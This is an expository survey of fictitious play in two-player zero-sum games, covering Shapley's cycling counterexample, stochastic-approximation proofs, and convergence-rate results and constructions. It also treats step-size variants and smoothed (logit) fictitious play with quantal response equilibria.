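In a zero-sum game A + B is zero and M is the duality gap. In the variation on rock-paper-scissors from Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1963), the extra term keeps the players away from equilibrium forever. Each cell lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

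| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player, who wants to answer row 1 with column 3, row 2 with column 1 and row 3 with column 2. In the only equilibrium, each player mixes evenly over the three actions and earns 1/3.

Suppose they start with row 1 and column 1. She has no reason to move, but he eventually switches to column 3. She then switches to row 3, he to column 2, she to row 2, he to column 1, and she back to row 1. Every pair on this cycle gives one player 1 and the other 0, so M′ = 1 − M and M approaches 1. Since M is 2/3 at equilibrium, the frequencies cannot converge to the equilibrium. Together the players earn 1 in every round on the cycle, compared with 2/3 at equilibrium.

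Shapley proved the failure differently, by tracking the lengths of the runs. He considered a class of games with the same ordering of payoffs, in which each player has a best, a middle and a worst payoff against each action of the opponent. While the players repeat (1, 1), row 1's lead over row 3 grows each round by the best payoff minus the worst. After the column player switches to column 3, row 3 catches up, but only by the best payoff minus the middle one per round. The run of (1, 3) must therefore be longer than the run of (1, 1), and the same holds at each of the six switches. If the best, middle and worst payoffs are always 2, 1 and 0, each run is at least twice as long as the one before, so a full cycle multiplies the run lengths by at least 64.

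In the game in the table, the middle and worst payoffs are equal, so this bound does not show that the runs grow. Shapley's finer analysis shows that they still lengthen over each full cycle, by a factor that tends to θ⁶ ≈ 9.9, where θ ≈ 1.466 solves θ³ − θ² = 1. The latest run in Shapley's game always accounts for about 32% of all rounds, whereas in rock-paper-scissors its share shrinks to zero. Each time a run of (1, 1) begins, the row player's frequencies are close to 0.13, 0.59 and 0.28, and the column player's are close to 0.41, 0.41 and 0.19.

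The cycle occurs however players break ties and whether they move simultaneously or in turn, and it also occurs in continuous time. Shapley's intuition was that fictitious play can fail only in games that combine coordination and competition. Whether play converges can also depend on where it starts. His argument begins with the pair (1, 1), but *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (Ganzfried, 2022) starts the players from random mixed strategies in one such game, and about a third of the runs reach equilibrium.

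### From continuous time to rounds

The cancellation also happens when play proceeds in rounds, but D, the number of rounds times the duality gap, can still rise. If the players choose row i and column j, the round adds the entry aᵢⱼ to the scores of both actions, and the two additions cancel in D. If i and j still have the best scores after the round, D stays the same. Otherwise, D rises by the amount by which other actions have overtaken them.

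In round 4 of the rock-paper-scissors run, for example, scissors is tied with paper, but both players choose paper once more. Scissors then leads by one point for each player, and D rises from 2 to 4. In continuous time, they would switch at the moment of the tie, and D would never change.

The overshoot is at most 2a per player per round, where a is again the largest absolute entry. This bound alone would let D grow in proportion to t, so it does not guarantee that the gap shrinks. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) points out that convergence in continuous time does not in general imply convergence in rounds. A proof for play in rounds must also show that the overshoots do not add up this fast.

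Stochastic approximation, which studies a step-by-step and possibly noisy update through a continuous-time equation, connects the continuous-time proof to actual play. The method plots the frequencies after each round at the time given by the sum of the step sizes so far, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, and joins the points with straight lines. Later steps are shorter, so the path follows the continuous equation more and more closely.

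The usual versions of this method require an equation whose right side changes smoothly, and best responses jump. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005), in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions*, therefore work with a differential inclusion,

z′ ∈ F(z),

where F(z) is a set of allowed directions instead of a single one. For fictitious play z is the pair (x, y), and F(z) contains every pair (b₁ − x, b₂ − y) in which b₁ and b₂ are best responses. The sets must be nonempty, closed, bounded and convex. Convexity means that at a tie every mixture of the tied directions is allowed, which is needed because a player who alternates quickly between two tied actions moves, on average, in a direction between them. The sets may also change only in such a way that a limit of allowed directions is still allowed, and their size may grow at most in proportion to z. Best responses meet all these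 conditions. Several solutions may start from the same point, since a tie leaves the next direction open.

The theorem of Benaïm and colleagues covers any process of the form

zₙ₊₁ − zₙ = γₙ₊₁ (fₙ + Uₙ₊₁), with fₙ in F(zₙ),

where γ is the step size and U is an error. It assumes that:

- the step sizes go to zero and have an infinite sum;
- the process stays bounded;
- over any stretch of fixed length in rescaled time, the accumulated errors γU go to zero as the stretch moves later.

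Random errors with mean zero and bounded variance satisfy the last condition if the step size is 1/n. Fictitious play has no errors of this kind, so U is zero. One step size γ multiplies the whole vector z, so both players' averages move at the same speed here too.

The theorem is that the process's set of limit points, the points it keeps returning to ever more closely, is internally chain transitive. Roughly, this means one can travel between any two points of the set by following exact solutions and making a finite number of small jumps. Precisely, a closed and bounded set L is internally chain transitive if, for any points p and q in L, any ε > 0 and any T > 0, there is a finite list of solution segments, each lying in L and lasting longer than T, such that the first starts within ε of p, each later one starts within ε of where the previous one stopped, and the last stops within ε of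 q.

The jumps matter because small errors can keep a process moving where an exact solution would stop. For example, suppose a point travels clockwise around a circle and slows to a halt at the top. Every exact solution converges to the top, but an arbitrarily small nudge past it sends the point round again. The whole circle is therefore internally chain transitive, and a process with vanishing errors could circle forever. So showing that every continuous path converges to equilibrium is not enough to show that actual play does.

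In zero-sum games the circling cannot happen, because the gap falls everywhere outside the set of equilibria. Benaïm and colleagues note that a weaker property than chain transitivity is enough here, namely that every point of the limit set lies on a solution that stays in the set for all past and future time. The gap at that point is at most e⁻ˢ times its value s time units earlier on that solution, and that earlier value cannot exceed the largest gap in the game. Since s can be arbitrarily large, the gap is zero. Every limit point is therefore an equilibrium, which proves Robinson's theorem without the induction.

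Chain transitivity is useful in other games. A two-by-two coordination game, where both players want to make the same choice, has three equilibria, and some solutions run from one equilibrium to another. These connecting segments satisfy the weaker property, so that property cannot exclude them as limits. But the segments are not internally chain transitive, so Benaïm and colleagues conclude that fictitious play converges to one of the three equilibria.

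### What the argument loses

The theorem gives no rate, and a more direct version of the argument, presented by Hofbauer and Sorin, shows why. If no entry of the matrix is larger than 1 in absolute value, the gap is at most 2, and a continuous path needs at most ln 200 ≈ 5.3 units of rescaled time to bring it down to 0.01. This corresponds to the stretch from round n to round 200n. For late enough n, the steps are so short that the actual path stays close to some exact solution throughout the stretch and therefore ends near equilibrium. The general approximation result used here guarantees that a suitable n exists but gives no formula for it.

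Play in rounds can actually converge much more slowly than continuous play. In the rock-paper-scissors run, the gap after nine rounds is 4/9. A continuous process starting there would have a gap of 0.0044 at time 900, while the players' actual gap after 900 rounds is 0.044, ten times as large.

Hofbauer and Sorin use the same argument for step sizes that do not shrink to zero. They show that, for any chosen distance, if the step size stays below a small enough bound, the frequencies eventually come within that distance of the equilibrium set and stay there. For example, if players discount the past by giving each round ρ times the weight of the next, with ρ slightly below 1, their step size approaches 1 − ρ. These players end up near equilibrium but in general do not settle on it, because the equilibrium set is unstable under this rule.

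### Approximate best responses

The continuous-time method also explains why best responses need not be exact. *A Weakened Form of Fictitious Play in Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (van der Genugten, 2000) introduced a version in which players may choose actions slightly worse than a best response, to speed up convergence. Its result covers only steps of 1/n and certain sequences of allowed errors. The broader class of rules described earlier, from *Generalised weakened fictitious play* (Leslie and Collins, 2006), removes both restrictions.

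An ε-best response is a strategy that earns at most ε less than the best one. In the diagonal game, if the row player believes the column player chooses action 1 with probability 0.4, action 1 earns 0.8 and action 2 earns 0.6, so action 2 is a 0.2-best response. It would be an exact best response if the belief were 1/3. As ε goes to zero, every ε-best response gets close to an exact best response to some nearby belief, so the process is still an approximate solution of the same differential inclusion. Leslie and Collins therefore require only that the allowed error εₙ goes to zero, at any speed.

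This is far more permissive than the extension of Robinson's proof by Cloud and colleagues, which requires a player's error in judging an average payoff to shrink like 1/t. It allows an error of 1/ln n, which goes to zero but is still 0.14 after 1,000 rounds. Here too, Leslie and Collins prove convergence without saying how long it takes.

Their result also covers players whose payoffs are changing. If the payoff matrix converges, a best response to the current matrix is an ε-best response in the limiting game, with ε going to zero. The players then converge to the equilibria of the limiting game, even though they never play exactly that game.

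Larger steps let beliefs travel further along the continuous paths, but each step also overshoots by more. With steps of 1/√n, 10,000 rounds cover about 200 units of rescaled time, compared with about 10 for steps of 1/n. Leslie and Collins simulated 200 rounds of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. With steps of 1/log(n + 2), which satisfy the conditions of the theorem, the beliefs showed no sign of settling, because the step size was still about 0.19 in the last round.

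## How fast fictitious play converges

Stochastic approximation gives no rate for fictitious play, but Robinson's induction does if we count the rounds at each step. If T rounds are enough to bring D/T below ε/2 in every smaller game, then 8aT/ε rounds are enough to bring the duality gap below ε in the full game. Each additional row or column therefore multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by 8a/ε and halves the error allowed in the smaller games. Over the m + n − 2 deletions in her proof, the bound grows like (1/ε)^(m+n−2), so after t rounds the gap is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)).

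Harold Shapiro published this bound in 1958. A year later, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks like t^(−1/2) in games of every size. For a 10-by-10 game, Shapiro's bound shrinks like t^(−1/18). If both constants were 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take 100¹⁸ = 10³⁶ rounds under the bound and 100² = 10,000 under the conjecture. Halving the gap would take 262,144 times as many rounds under the bound and four times as many under the conjecture. The bound's constant is far above 1. Multiplying out the factors in Robinson's proof, for payoffs of at most 1, gives about 10⁹⁸ rounds for a gap of 0.01.

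Daskalakis and Pan list reasons for believing Karlin's conjecture. Many related learning rules converge at rate t^(−1/2), and continuous-time fictitious play converges at rate 1/t. They also distinguish a strong form of the conjecture, in which the rate holds however the players break ties, even if they break them differently from round to round. In the weak form, the rate holds only if ties are broken by a consistent rule, such as always taking the lowest-numbered action, or at random.

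### Slow play through ties

Daskalakis and Pan disproved the strong form with a game whose payoff matrix is the n-by-n identity matrix. The row player wins 1 if the two choices match and nothing otherwise, so her score for an action is the number of times the column player has chosen it. She therefore plays his most frequent action, he plays her least frequent one, and D is his highest count minus her lowest.

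When each player has two actions and ties go to whichever choice makes D larger, the row player has chosen each action 15 times after 30 rounds, while the column player has chosen one action 10 times and the other 20 times. D is then 5, and the gap, which is D divided by the number of rounds, is 1/6. In general, D is 2k − 1 after t = 2k(2k − 1) rounds, so the gap is 1/(2k), or roughly 1/√t, which is still Karlin's rate.

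With three actions, the players can do worse by going through the two-action run again and again. Each epoch starts when the row player's three counts are equal:

- She repeats the action that the column player has chosen most often. He divides his rounds between the other two actions until his three counts are equal. This takes 3D rounds and leaves D unchanged.
- All three actions now tie for her, and the two that she has not been repeating tie for him. Both players keep to those two actions and go through the two-action run from its beginning until her counts are equal again. This takes 6D rounds, and D grows by the amount it reaches in the two-action run, about √(6D).

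Working through the first epochs by hand gives:

| After round | Row player's counts | Column player's counts | D | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 12 | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 4, 2 | 2 | 0.167 |
| 30 | 10, 10, 10 | 6, 15, 9 | 5 | 0.167 |
| 75 | 25, 25, 25 | 35, 15, 25 | 10 | 0.133 |
| 165 | 55, 55, 55 | 35, 72, 58 | 17 | 0.103 |

Each epoch takes 9D rounds and increases D by only about √(6D). After i epochs, D is therefore of order i² and the number of rounds t is of order i³, so the gap shrinks like t^(−1/3). The recursion gives a gap of about 0.55 × t^(−1/3), so reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 170,000 rounds, compared with 9,900 in the two-action run.

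A four-action run can repeat the three-action run in the same way, and so on, which gives a rate of t^(−1/n) for n actions. With ten actions and a constant of 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take 10²⁰ rounds. So if ties can be broken arbitrarily, no one can raise Shapiro's exponent of 1/18 for a 10-by-10 game above 1/10.

The run depends on a tie rule that changes with the history of play. For example, the column player has to divide his rounds between two tied actions in a specific proportion, although he is indifferent between them. When Daskalakis and Pan simulated the same games with random tie-breaking, the gap seemed to shrink like t^(−1/2), both there and in games with random payoffs. Their result left the weak form open.

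### Games where the conjectured rate holds

Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved the weak form for every matrix with positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This class includes the identity matrix and the diagonal game with entries 2 and 1. Each player must break ties by a fixed ranking of the actions, but the two players' rankings and starting strategies may differ. The gap is then at most a constant times the largest entry divided by √t, regardless of the number of actions.

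In these games the row player chases the column player. While both play action i, the column player's loss from i keeps growing until he switches to some action j. The row player stays on i until her score for j catches up with her score for i, and then she follows him to j. D can rise only when a player switches, so each chase adds at most a constant to it. The length of a chase depends on how far the score of j is behind, and this gap grows in proportion to D. After s chases D is at most of order s, and if it grows that fast, the chases take of order s² rounds in total. D is therefore at most of order √t.

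Several columns may tie for the lowest score when the column player leaves action i, and their scores do not change while the row player stays on i. If a fixed ranking breaks ties, he therefore keeps choosing the same column until she follows him. In the three-action run of Daskalakis and Pan, he instead divides his rounds between the two tied columns, which makes his counts equal and allows the two-action run to start again.

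Abernethy and colleagues also show that this rate is the best possible. On the identity matrix, if both players start with a single action, the gap is at least of order 1/(n√t). They thought the weak form was probably true in general.

*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) added a second class of games, in which n actions form a circle. Each action beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with all the others. Wins may differ in size, and with three actions and equal wins the game is rock-paper-scissors. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t if both players start from the same strategy and break ties by the same rule, whatever it is.

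Under these conditions the two players always choose the same action. Once D has risen above its initial value, they move around the circle, each time switching to the action that beats the current one. The only possible tie is between the current action and the next. The next action's score rises in every round, so a tie rule can delay the switch by at most one round. The counting is then the same as for diagonal matrices, since D rises by at most a constant per switch and the runs lengthen in proportion to D.

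That one round can still matter a great deal. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that when all wins are equal, one tie-breaking rule keeps D bounded, so the gap shrinks like 1/t. This can happen in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Suppose both players open with rock and switch as soon as another action ties with the current one. The highest score then stays at 1, D stays at 2, and the gap is 2/t. The gap reaches 0.01 after 200 rounds, compared with about 17,800 when ties go to the lowest-numbered action.

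### A slow game without ties

The weak form of Karlin's conjecture is also false. Wang constructed a 10-by-10 game in which the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3). No ties occur after the first round, so no tie-breaking rule can make convergence faster.

The game's payoff matrix is skew-symmetric (A = −Aᵀ), as in rock-paper-scissors, so players who start with the same choice and never face a tie keep making the same choice as each other. The gap is then twice the highest score divided by t.

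Nine of the ten actions form three blocks, each with the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors. The payoffs between blocks are much smaller, about 0.02 to 0.08 in absolute value, and are also cyclic: block 2 beats block 1, block 3 beats block 2, and block 1 beats block 3. While the players use block 1, every score in block 2 rises a little each round and every score in block 3 falls. Eventually block 2 overtakes block 1 and the players move there, then to block 3 and back to block 1.

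The players thus go through two nested loops, following the ordinary rock-paper-scissors run within a block in the inner loop and moving from block to block in the outer loop. The kth visit to a block reproduces the part of the ordinary run between round 36k² + 12k − 12 and round 144k² + 608k + 646. For example, visit 10 covers rounds 3,708 to 21,126 of the ordinary run, and visit 11 goes back to round 4,476 in a different block.

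Fictitious play converges slowly in this game because play within each block returns to earlier points. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the highest score after t rounds is about 2√t/3. It rises only at switches, which become rarer as the runs get longer. Each return to an earlier point in play brings back shorter runs and more frequent switches. The payoffs between blocks make the return possible, because the three scores of an idle block change by different amounts while the players are in the other two blocks. Wang wrote down the equations that these payoffs must satisfy for the scores to be in the right position at every visit, and found a solution by computer search.

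During visit k the highest score rises by about 4k, and the visit takes about 108k² rounds. After k visits the highest score is therefore about 2k² and the number of rounds about 36k³, so the gap is

2 × 2k² / 36k³ = 1/(9k) ≈ 0.37 × t^(−1/3).

In Wang's simulation it was about 0.36 × t^(−1/3).

Both players choose the tenth action only in the first round, when all actions tie. The lowest-number rule would give the same choice if this action were listed first. The tenth action's payoffs, which go up to 80, give the other nine actions the starting scores that the construction needs, with tiny differences that prevent later ties.

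The slowdown is noticeable at ordinary run lengths. After 101,000 rounds, the gap is about 0.0105 by Wang's formulas, compared with 0.0042 in the ordinary rock-paper-scissors run.

### Arbitrarily slow rates

In autumn 2026 Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and colleagues showed that fictitious play can converge more slowly than t^(−1/3). For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a skew-symmetric game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks exactly at the rate t^(−1/k). Both players start with the same prescribed action, and from then on each has a single best response in every round. So for any exponent c > 0, even 1/1000, there is a zero-sum game in which fictitious play converges more slowly than t^(−c). They developed the construction in exchanges with ChatGPT and Gemini and verified it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

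The construction begins with rock-paper-scissors, which has the rate t^(−1/2), and turns each game into a larger and slower one. Take the step from k = 2 to k = 3. Abernethy and colleagues divide the rock-paper-scissors run into phases. Phase q goes once through the three actions, in runs of 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7 rounds, and raises the highest score by 1. In the larger game, cycle q has three stages:

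- **Replay.** The players go through rock-paper-scissors phases q to 2q − 1. For q = 10 this takes 1,485 rounds and raises the highest score by 10.
- **Endpoint.** One new action has a score that stays just below the highest score throughout the replay and overtakes it at the very end. The players choose this action once, which makes one of the reset actions the best response.
- **Reset.** The players go through six further new actions in turn. The first three lower the scores of rock, paper and scissors, and the last three raise them again, by amounts that leave the three scores in the position they need for the start of phase q + 1. The highest score stays essentially constant, and the stage takes of order q² rounds.

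After the replay, the rock-paper-scissors scores are in the position for phase 2q. Without the reset, the players would continue from there with ever longer runs, but the reset sends them back, as in Wang's game. Cycle q raises the highest score by about q and takes on the order of q² rounds. After q cycles, the highest score is of order q² and the number of rounds is of order q³, so the gap shrinks like 1/q, or t^(−1/3).

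The general step follows the same pattern. If a game has rate t^(−1/k), replaying it in cycle q raises the highest score by an amount of order q^(k−1) and takes on the order of q^k rounds. After q cycles, the highest score is of order q^k and the number of rounds is of order q^(k+1), so the new rate is t^(−1/(k+1)).

Choosing the payoffs is difficult because a single fixed matrix has to produce the right reset in every cycle, although the cycles keep getting longer. The payoffs of the reset actions against the old actions determine how a reset changes the old scores and, because the matrix is skew-symmetric, how the old actions change the reset scores during a replay. Abernethy and colleagues write the scores and run lengths as polynomials in q, so matching a finite number of coefficients gives the right reset in every cycle. Polynomials of degree k have k + 1 coefficients, so they use two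 groups of k + 1 reset actions. With the endpoint action, the step adds 2k + 3 actions. Because the step keeps a single copy of the smaller game, the number of actions grows only with the square of k. Wang's design needs three copies, and repeating it would multiply the number of actions at every step.

The table sets these rates beside the slowest possible rate under adversarial ties that Daskalakis and Pan achieved and beside Shapiro's bound for games of the same size:

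| Actions per player | No ties after round 1 | Adversarial ties | Shapiro's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | t^(−1/3) | t^(−1/11) | t^(−1/20) |
| 20 | t^(−1/4) | t^(−1/20) | t^(−1/38) |
| 44 | t^(−1/6) | t^(−1/44) | t^(−1/86) |
| 76 | t^(−1/8) | t^(−1/76) | t^(−1/150) |

In the examples without ties, the exponent shrinks roughly like 1/√n, while the bound allows it to shrink like 1/n. It is an open question whether fictitious play can be that slow in games without ties. The action counts in the table are not the smallest possible. Abernethy and colleagues also have a 7-by-7 game with rate t^(−1/3), and starting from it saves four actions at every later step. They leave open which properties of a game guarantee Karlin's rate.

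These rates describe the very long run. If the payoffs of the eleven-action game are scaled so that the largest is 1, the gap eventually follows 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ × t^(−1/3), but it has fallen to 0.01 after about 200 rounds. Before scaling, the prescribed first action has payoffs of up to 3 million, while no other payoff exceeds 7.5, so at first the scores hardly change and the gap falls like 1/t. In the twenty-action game, the first cycle alone takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds. Abernethy and colleagues chose generous parameters to make the proof work and do not claim that such sizes are necessary. Wang's game is more worrying in practice because its slow rate appears within 100,000 rounds.

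In all these games without ties, the two players have the same tally, step size and best response in every round, yet convergence can still be arbitrarily slow. Using the same rule is enough for the players to converge in a zero-sum game, but it does not guarantee any particular speed. The constructions do not show whether players with different step sizes would converge faster or slower, because the scores stay in position only if both players move together.

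### Choosing the step size to shrink the gap

Fictitious play takes a step of size 1/(t + 1) in round t + 1, whether or not such a step reduces the gap. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, propose a variant called almost greedy fictitious play, which chooses the step instead. If i and j are best responses to the current pair of strategies (x, y), the next pair is

(1 − η)(x, y) + η(eᵢ, eⱼ),

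where η is the number between δ and 1 that makes the duality gap of the new pair as small as possible, and δ is a small positive constant.

As long as i and j remain best responses, a step of size η multiplies the gap by exactly 1 − η. The payoff aᵢⱼ cancels, as in continuous time, because both players use the same η. Larger steps therefore shrink the gap more until another action becomes a best response, and the rule chooses a step of about that size.

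Rock-paper-scissors shows why η needs a lower limit. Suppose both players start with rock, where the gap is 2. The best step towards paper is 2/3, which gives a mix of one third rock and two thirds paper, with a gap of 2/3. Paper and scissors now tie as best responses. If the players break the tie in favour of paper, any further step towards paper increases the gap, so the best η is zero and they are stuck. The minimum step δ gets them moving again, since even a tiny step towards paper makes scissors the only best response. In Markakis and Santorinaios's first experiment, which had no minimum step, rounding errors of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ had the same effect. Apart from these tiny steps, the step sizes were 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, and the gap after m such steps is 2/(3m).

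Their theorem gives a gap of order 1/(κT) after T rounds, down to a floor of order √(δ/κ), where κ depends on the game. In practice, with δ = 10⁻⁴, the gap in rock-paper-scissors levelled off slightly below 0.01. To go lower, a player can reduce δ as play continues.

The theorem is weaker than it looks because of how its proof uses κ. Markakis and Santorinaios take the ratio of the best responses' lead over the next-best action to the duality gap, and define κ as the largest value of this ratio over all strategy pairs outside equilibrium. The proof uses κ as a lower bound on the ratio in every round, which requires the smallest value instead. Over all pairs, the smallest value can be zero. In rock-paper-scissors, the lead is almost zero close to the pair where both players play one third rock and two thirds paper, while the gap there is about 2/3. The proof would need a positive lower bound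 along the path the players take, and the paper does not establish one. Markakis and Santorinaios say that they could not bound κ.

The evidence for the rule is therefore experimental. In games with random payoffs, the gap fell roughly like n/T with both 50 and 500 actions per player, while ordinary fictitious play typically manages 1/√T. Each round takes more computing because the program has to search for the best η, but on a 50-by-50 game the variant reached a gap of 10⁻⁴ in just over 4 seconds, compared with about 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play. Markakis and Santorinaios note that Karlin's conjecture is still open for random games and suggest that bounding κ for such games could be a step towards settling it.

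The variant suits a program that computes an equilibrium by playing both sides. Two opponents would each have to compute the same η in every round from both players' current strategies. If only one did, aᵢⱼ would no longer cancel and the gap might not fall.

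## Smoothed fictitious play

Under ordinary fictitious play, a player nearly always plays one action with certainty, so her strategy does not settle even when the frequencies of her actions do. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) point out in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* that a tiny change in her belief can flip her choice. In the diagonal game with payoffs 2 and 1, a row player always plays action 2 if she believes that the column player chooses action 1 with probability 0.32, but always plays action 1 if she believes that probability is 0.34.

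A player using fictitious play always chooses a best response to her belief about the opponent, so an opponent who can work out that belief also knows her next action. She also never tries an action that looks inferior. This does no harm while she knows her payoff matrix and sees the opponent's actions, but a player who has to learn her payoffs by trying actions could abandon a good one after a few bad rounds.

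In the 1993 journal version of *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Kreps proposed that the probability of an action rise gradually with its expected payoff.

### Payoff shocks and entropy

In their version, each action's payoff gets a small random shock before every round. The player sees her own shocks and picks the action with the highest total. Her opponent does not see them, so to him she is playing a mixed strategy. The idea goes back to John Harsanyi, who used random payoffs in 1973 to explain why players would mix.

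The second version has no shocks. The player chooses a mixed strategy directly and receives a bonus for spreading her probabilities. Let uᵢ be the expected payoff of action i against her current belief y, so that u = Ay. She picks the strategy x that maximises

Σ xᵢuᵢ + τH(x), where H(x) = −Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ.

H is the entropy of x. It is zero if she plays one action with certainty and reaches its maximum, ln m, if she mixes evenly over all m actions. The temperature τ sets the weight of the bonus. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, interpret such a term as a cost of control, since tossing a fair coin is easier than playing an action with probability 1/999.

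The solution takes a few lines. Raising xᵢ slightly changes the objective at the rate uᵢ − τ(ln xᵢ + 1). At the maximum this rate must equal the same number c for every action, because otherwise the player could gain by shifting probability from an action with a low rate to one with a high rate. Solving for xᵢ gives exp(uᵢ/τ) × exp(−1 − c/τ). The second factor is the same for all actions and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so

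xᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

This is the logit response. For the column player, uᵢ is the negative of the expected loss. The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their payoffs, divided by τ. At temperature 0.1, the row player above chooses action 1 with probability 0.40 if her belief is 0.32 and with probability 0.55 if it is 0.34. As τ goes to zero, the logit response approaches the exact best response, and as τ grows, it approaches an even mix.

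Shocks lead to the same formula if they follow the extreme value distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove more generally that for any distribution of shocks that has a positive density everywhere and produces smoothly varying choice probabilities, some bonus function produces the same probabilities. A small rise in the payoff of action j takes probability from action i only when the shocks leave the two nearly tied for first place. A small rise in the payoff of i takes probability from j in the same cases, so the two effects are equal. Because of this symmetry, the choice probabilities are the slopes of a single convex function, from which Hofbauer and Sandholm construct the bonus.

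Some bonuses cannot be replaced by random shocks. With four or more actions, for example, no distribution of shocks reproduces the choices that the bonus Σ ln xᵢ generates. The bonus version is therefore more general, and it is also easier to analyse.

Smoothed fictitious play changes only how players choose their actions. Each player still tallies the opponent's past actions and computes expected payoffs against the resulting empirical frequencies, but then draws an action from the logit probabilities for those payoffs.

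### Quantal response equilibrium

Two players who both use smoothed best responses generally cannot settle at a Nash equilibrium. In the diagonal game, each player's two actions earn the same payoff at the Nash equilibrium, so both players would respond by mixing evenly, but the equilibrium probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. The resting point is instead a quantal response equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is the smoothed best response to the other. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the term in 1995, and the same pair is sometimes called a Nash distribution.

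Let p and q be the probabilities with which the row and the column player choose action 1. Her two actions earn 2q and 1 − q, which differ by 3q − 1, and his cost 2p and 1 − p, which differ by 3p − 1. The logit formula then gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3q − 1)/τ)) and q = 1 / (1 + exp((3p − 1)/τ)).

Solving these equations numerically gives:

| Temperature | p | q | Duality gap | Upper bound on the gap |
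|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.362 | 0.246 | 1.386 |
| 0.1 | 0.359 | 0.314 | 0.045 | 0.139 |
| 0.01 | 0.336 | 0.331 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | |

A player who smooths chooses an action less than half the time only if it looks worse than the other one. At temperature 0.1 the column player chooses column 1 with probability 0.314, so column 1 must give him a lower expected payoff than column 2, which requires p to be above 1/3. The row player chooses row 1 with probability 0.359, so row 1 must give him a lower expected payoff than row 2, which requires q to be below 1/3.

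The upper bound in the last column follows from the definition of the smoothed response. Since x maximises expected payoff plus τH(x), and the best single action has zero entropy, the expected payoff of x is at most τH(x) below the best possible. H(x) is at most ln m, so adding the two players' shortfalls bounds the duality gap at a quantal response equilibrium by τ(ln m + ln n), where m and n are their numbers of actions. Arslantas and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that the value of the smoothed game exceeds the ordinary value by at most τ ln m and falls below it by at most τ ln n.

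The number of actions has little effect on the bound because it enters through a logarithm. Two players with 100 actions each can guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 with a temperature of about 0.0011, and with 10 actions each, about 0.0022 is enough. In the diagonal game, the true gap is a fifth to a third of the bound. Rock-paper-scissors has no bias, because the even mix is the smoothed response to itself at every temperature.

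### Why the strategies converge

Before 2002, the known convergence results for smoothed fictitious play covered only games in which every player has two actions. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that in every two-player zero-sum game, from any starting point, the players' empirical frequencies converge with probability one to the game's unique quantal response equilibrium. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function from an earlier version of a paper by Hofbauer and Hopkins.

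The starting point is that the smoothed game is still strictly competitive. The row player maximises xᵀAy + τ₁H(x) and the column player minimises xᵀAy − τ₂H(y), where each may have a temperature of their own. These two objectives are not opposites. But the row player cannot influence H(y), so subtracting τ₂H(y) from her objective leaves her choices unchanged, and the column player's choices do not change if τ₁H(x) enters his. Both then care about the same quantity,

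F(x, y) = xᵀAy + τ₁H(x) − τ₂H(y),

which she maximises and he minimises. The duality gap of this game is

V(x, y) = maxₓ′ F(x′, y) − min_y′ F(x, y′),

where x′ and y′ range over all mixed strategies. It is zero exactly at a quantal response equilibrium.

In continuous time, the frequencies follow the equations of the exact rule, x′ = b₁ − x and y′ = b₂ − y, except that b₁ and b₂ are now smoothed best responses. (Here ′ again means the rate of change.) Hofbauer and Hopkins split V into the row player's possible improvement and the column player's. The rate of change of the first contains the term (b₁ − x)ᵀA(b₂ − y), and the rate of change of the second contains the same term with a minus sign. They cancel, as the payoff b₁ᵀAb₂ did under the exact rule, and what remains is

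V′ = −τ₁ Σᵢ (ln b₁ᵢ − ln xᵢ)(b₁ᵢ − xᵢ) − τ₂ Σⱼ (ln b₂ⱼ − ln yⱼ)(b₂ⱼ − yⱼ).

The two brackets in each product always have the same sign, so V falls whenever x differs from b₁ or y from b₂. The payoff F is also concave in x and convex in y, the case Hofbauer and Sorin covered, so V falls at least as fast as 1/t.

The limit is unique because V is strictly convex in the pair (x, y), and a strictly convex function has only one minimum. The highest smoothed payoff available against y is the maximum of functions that are linear in y, so it is convex. The other player's term is convex for the same reason, and minus the entropy is strictly convex.

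To carry this over to play in rounds, Hofbauer and Sandholm use stochastic approximation. The players now draw their actions, so every round adds noise that has to average out. This leads to a stricter condition on the step sizes. The full set of conditions is:

- The step sizes shrink to zero and have an infinite sum, and the sum of their squares is finite. Hofbauer and Sandholm use 1/t. Arslantas and colleagues impose the condition on the squares only on players who smooth. It admits steps of 1/t^0.6 but not 1/√t, which is small enough for exact best responses.
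- The bonus function is strictly concave, so that each belief has one smoothed response.
- The slope of the bonus function grows without limit as any probability goes to zero. Every action then keeps a positive probability. Entropy has this property, but a penalty on the squares of the probabilities does not.
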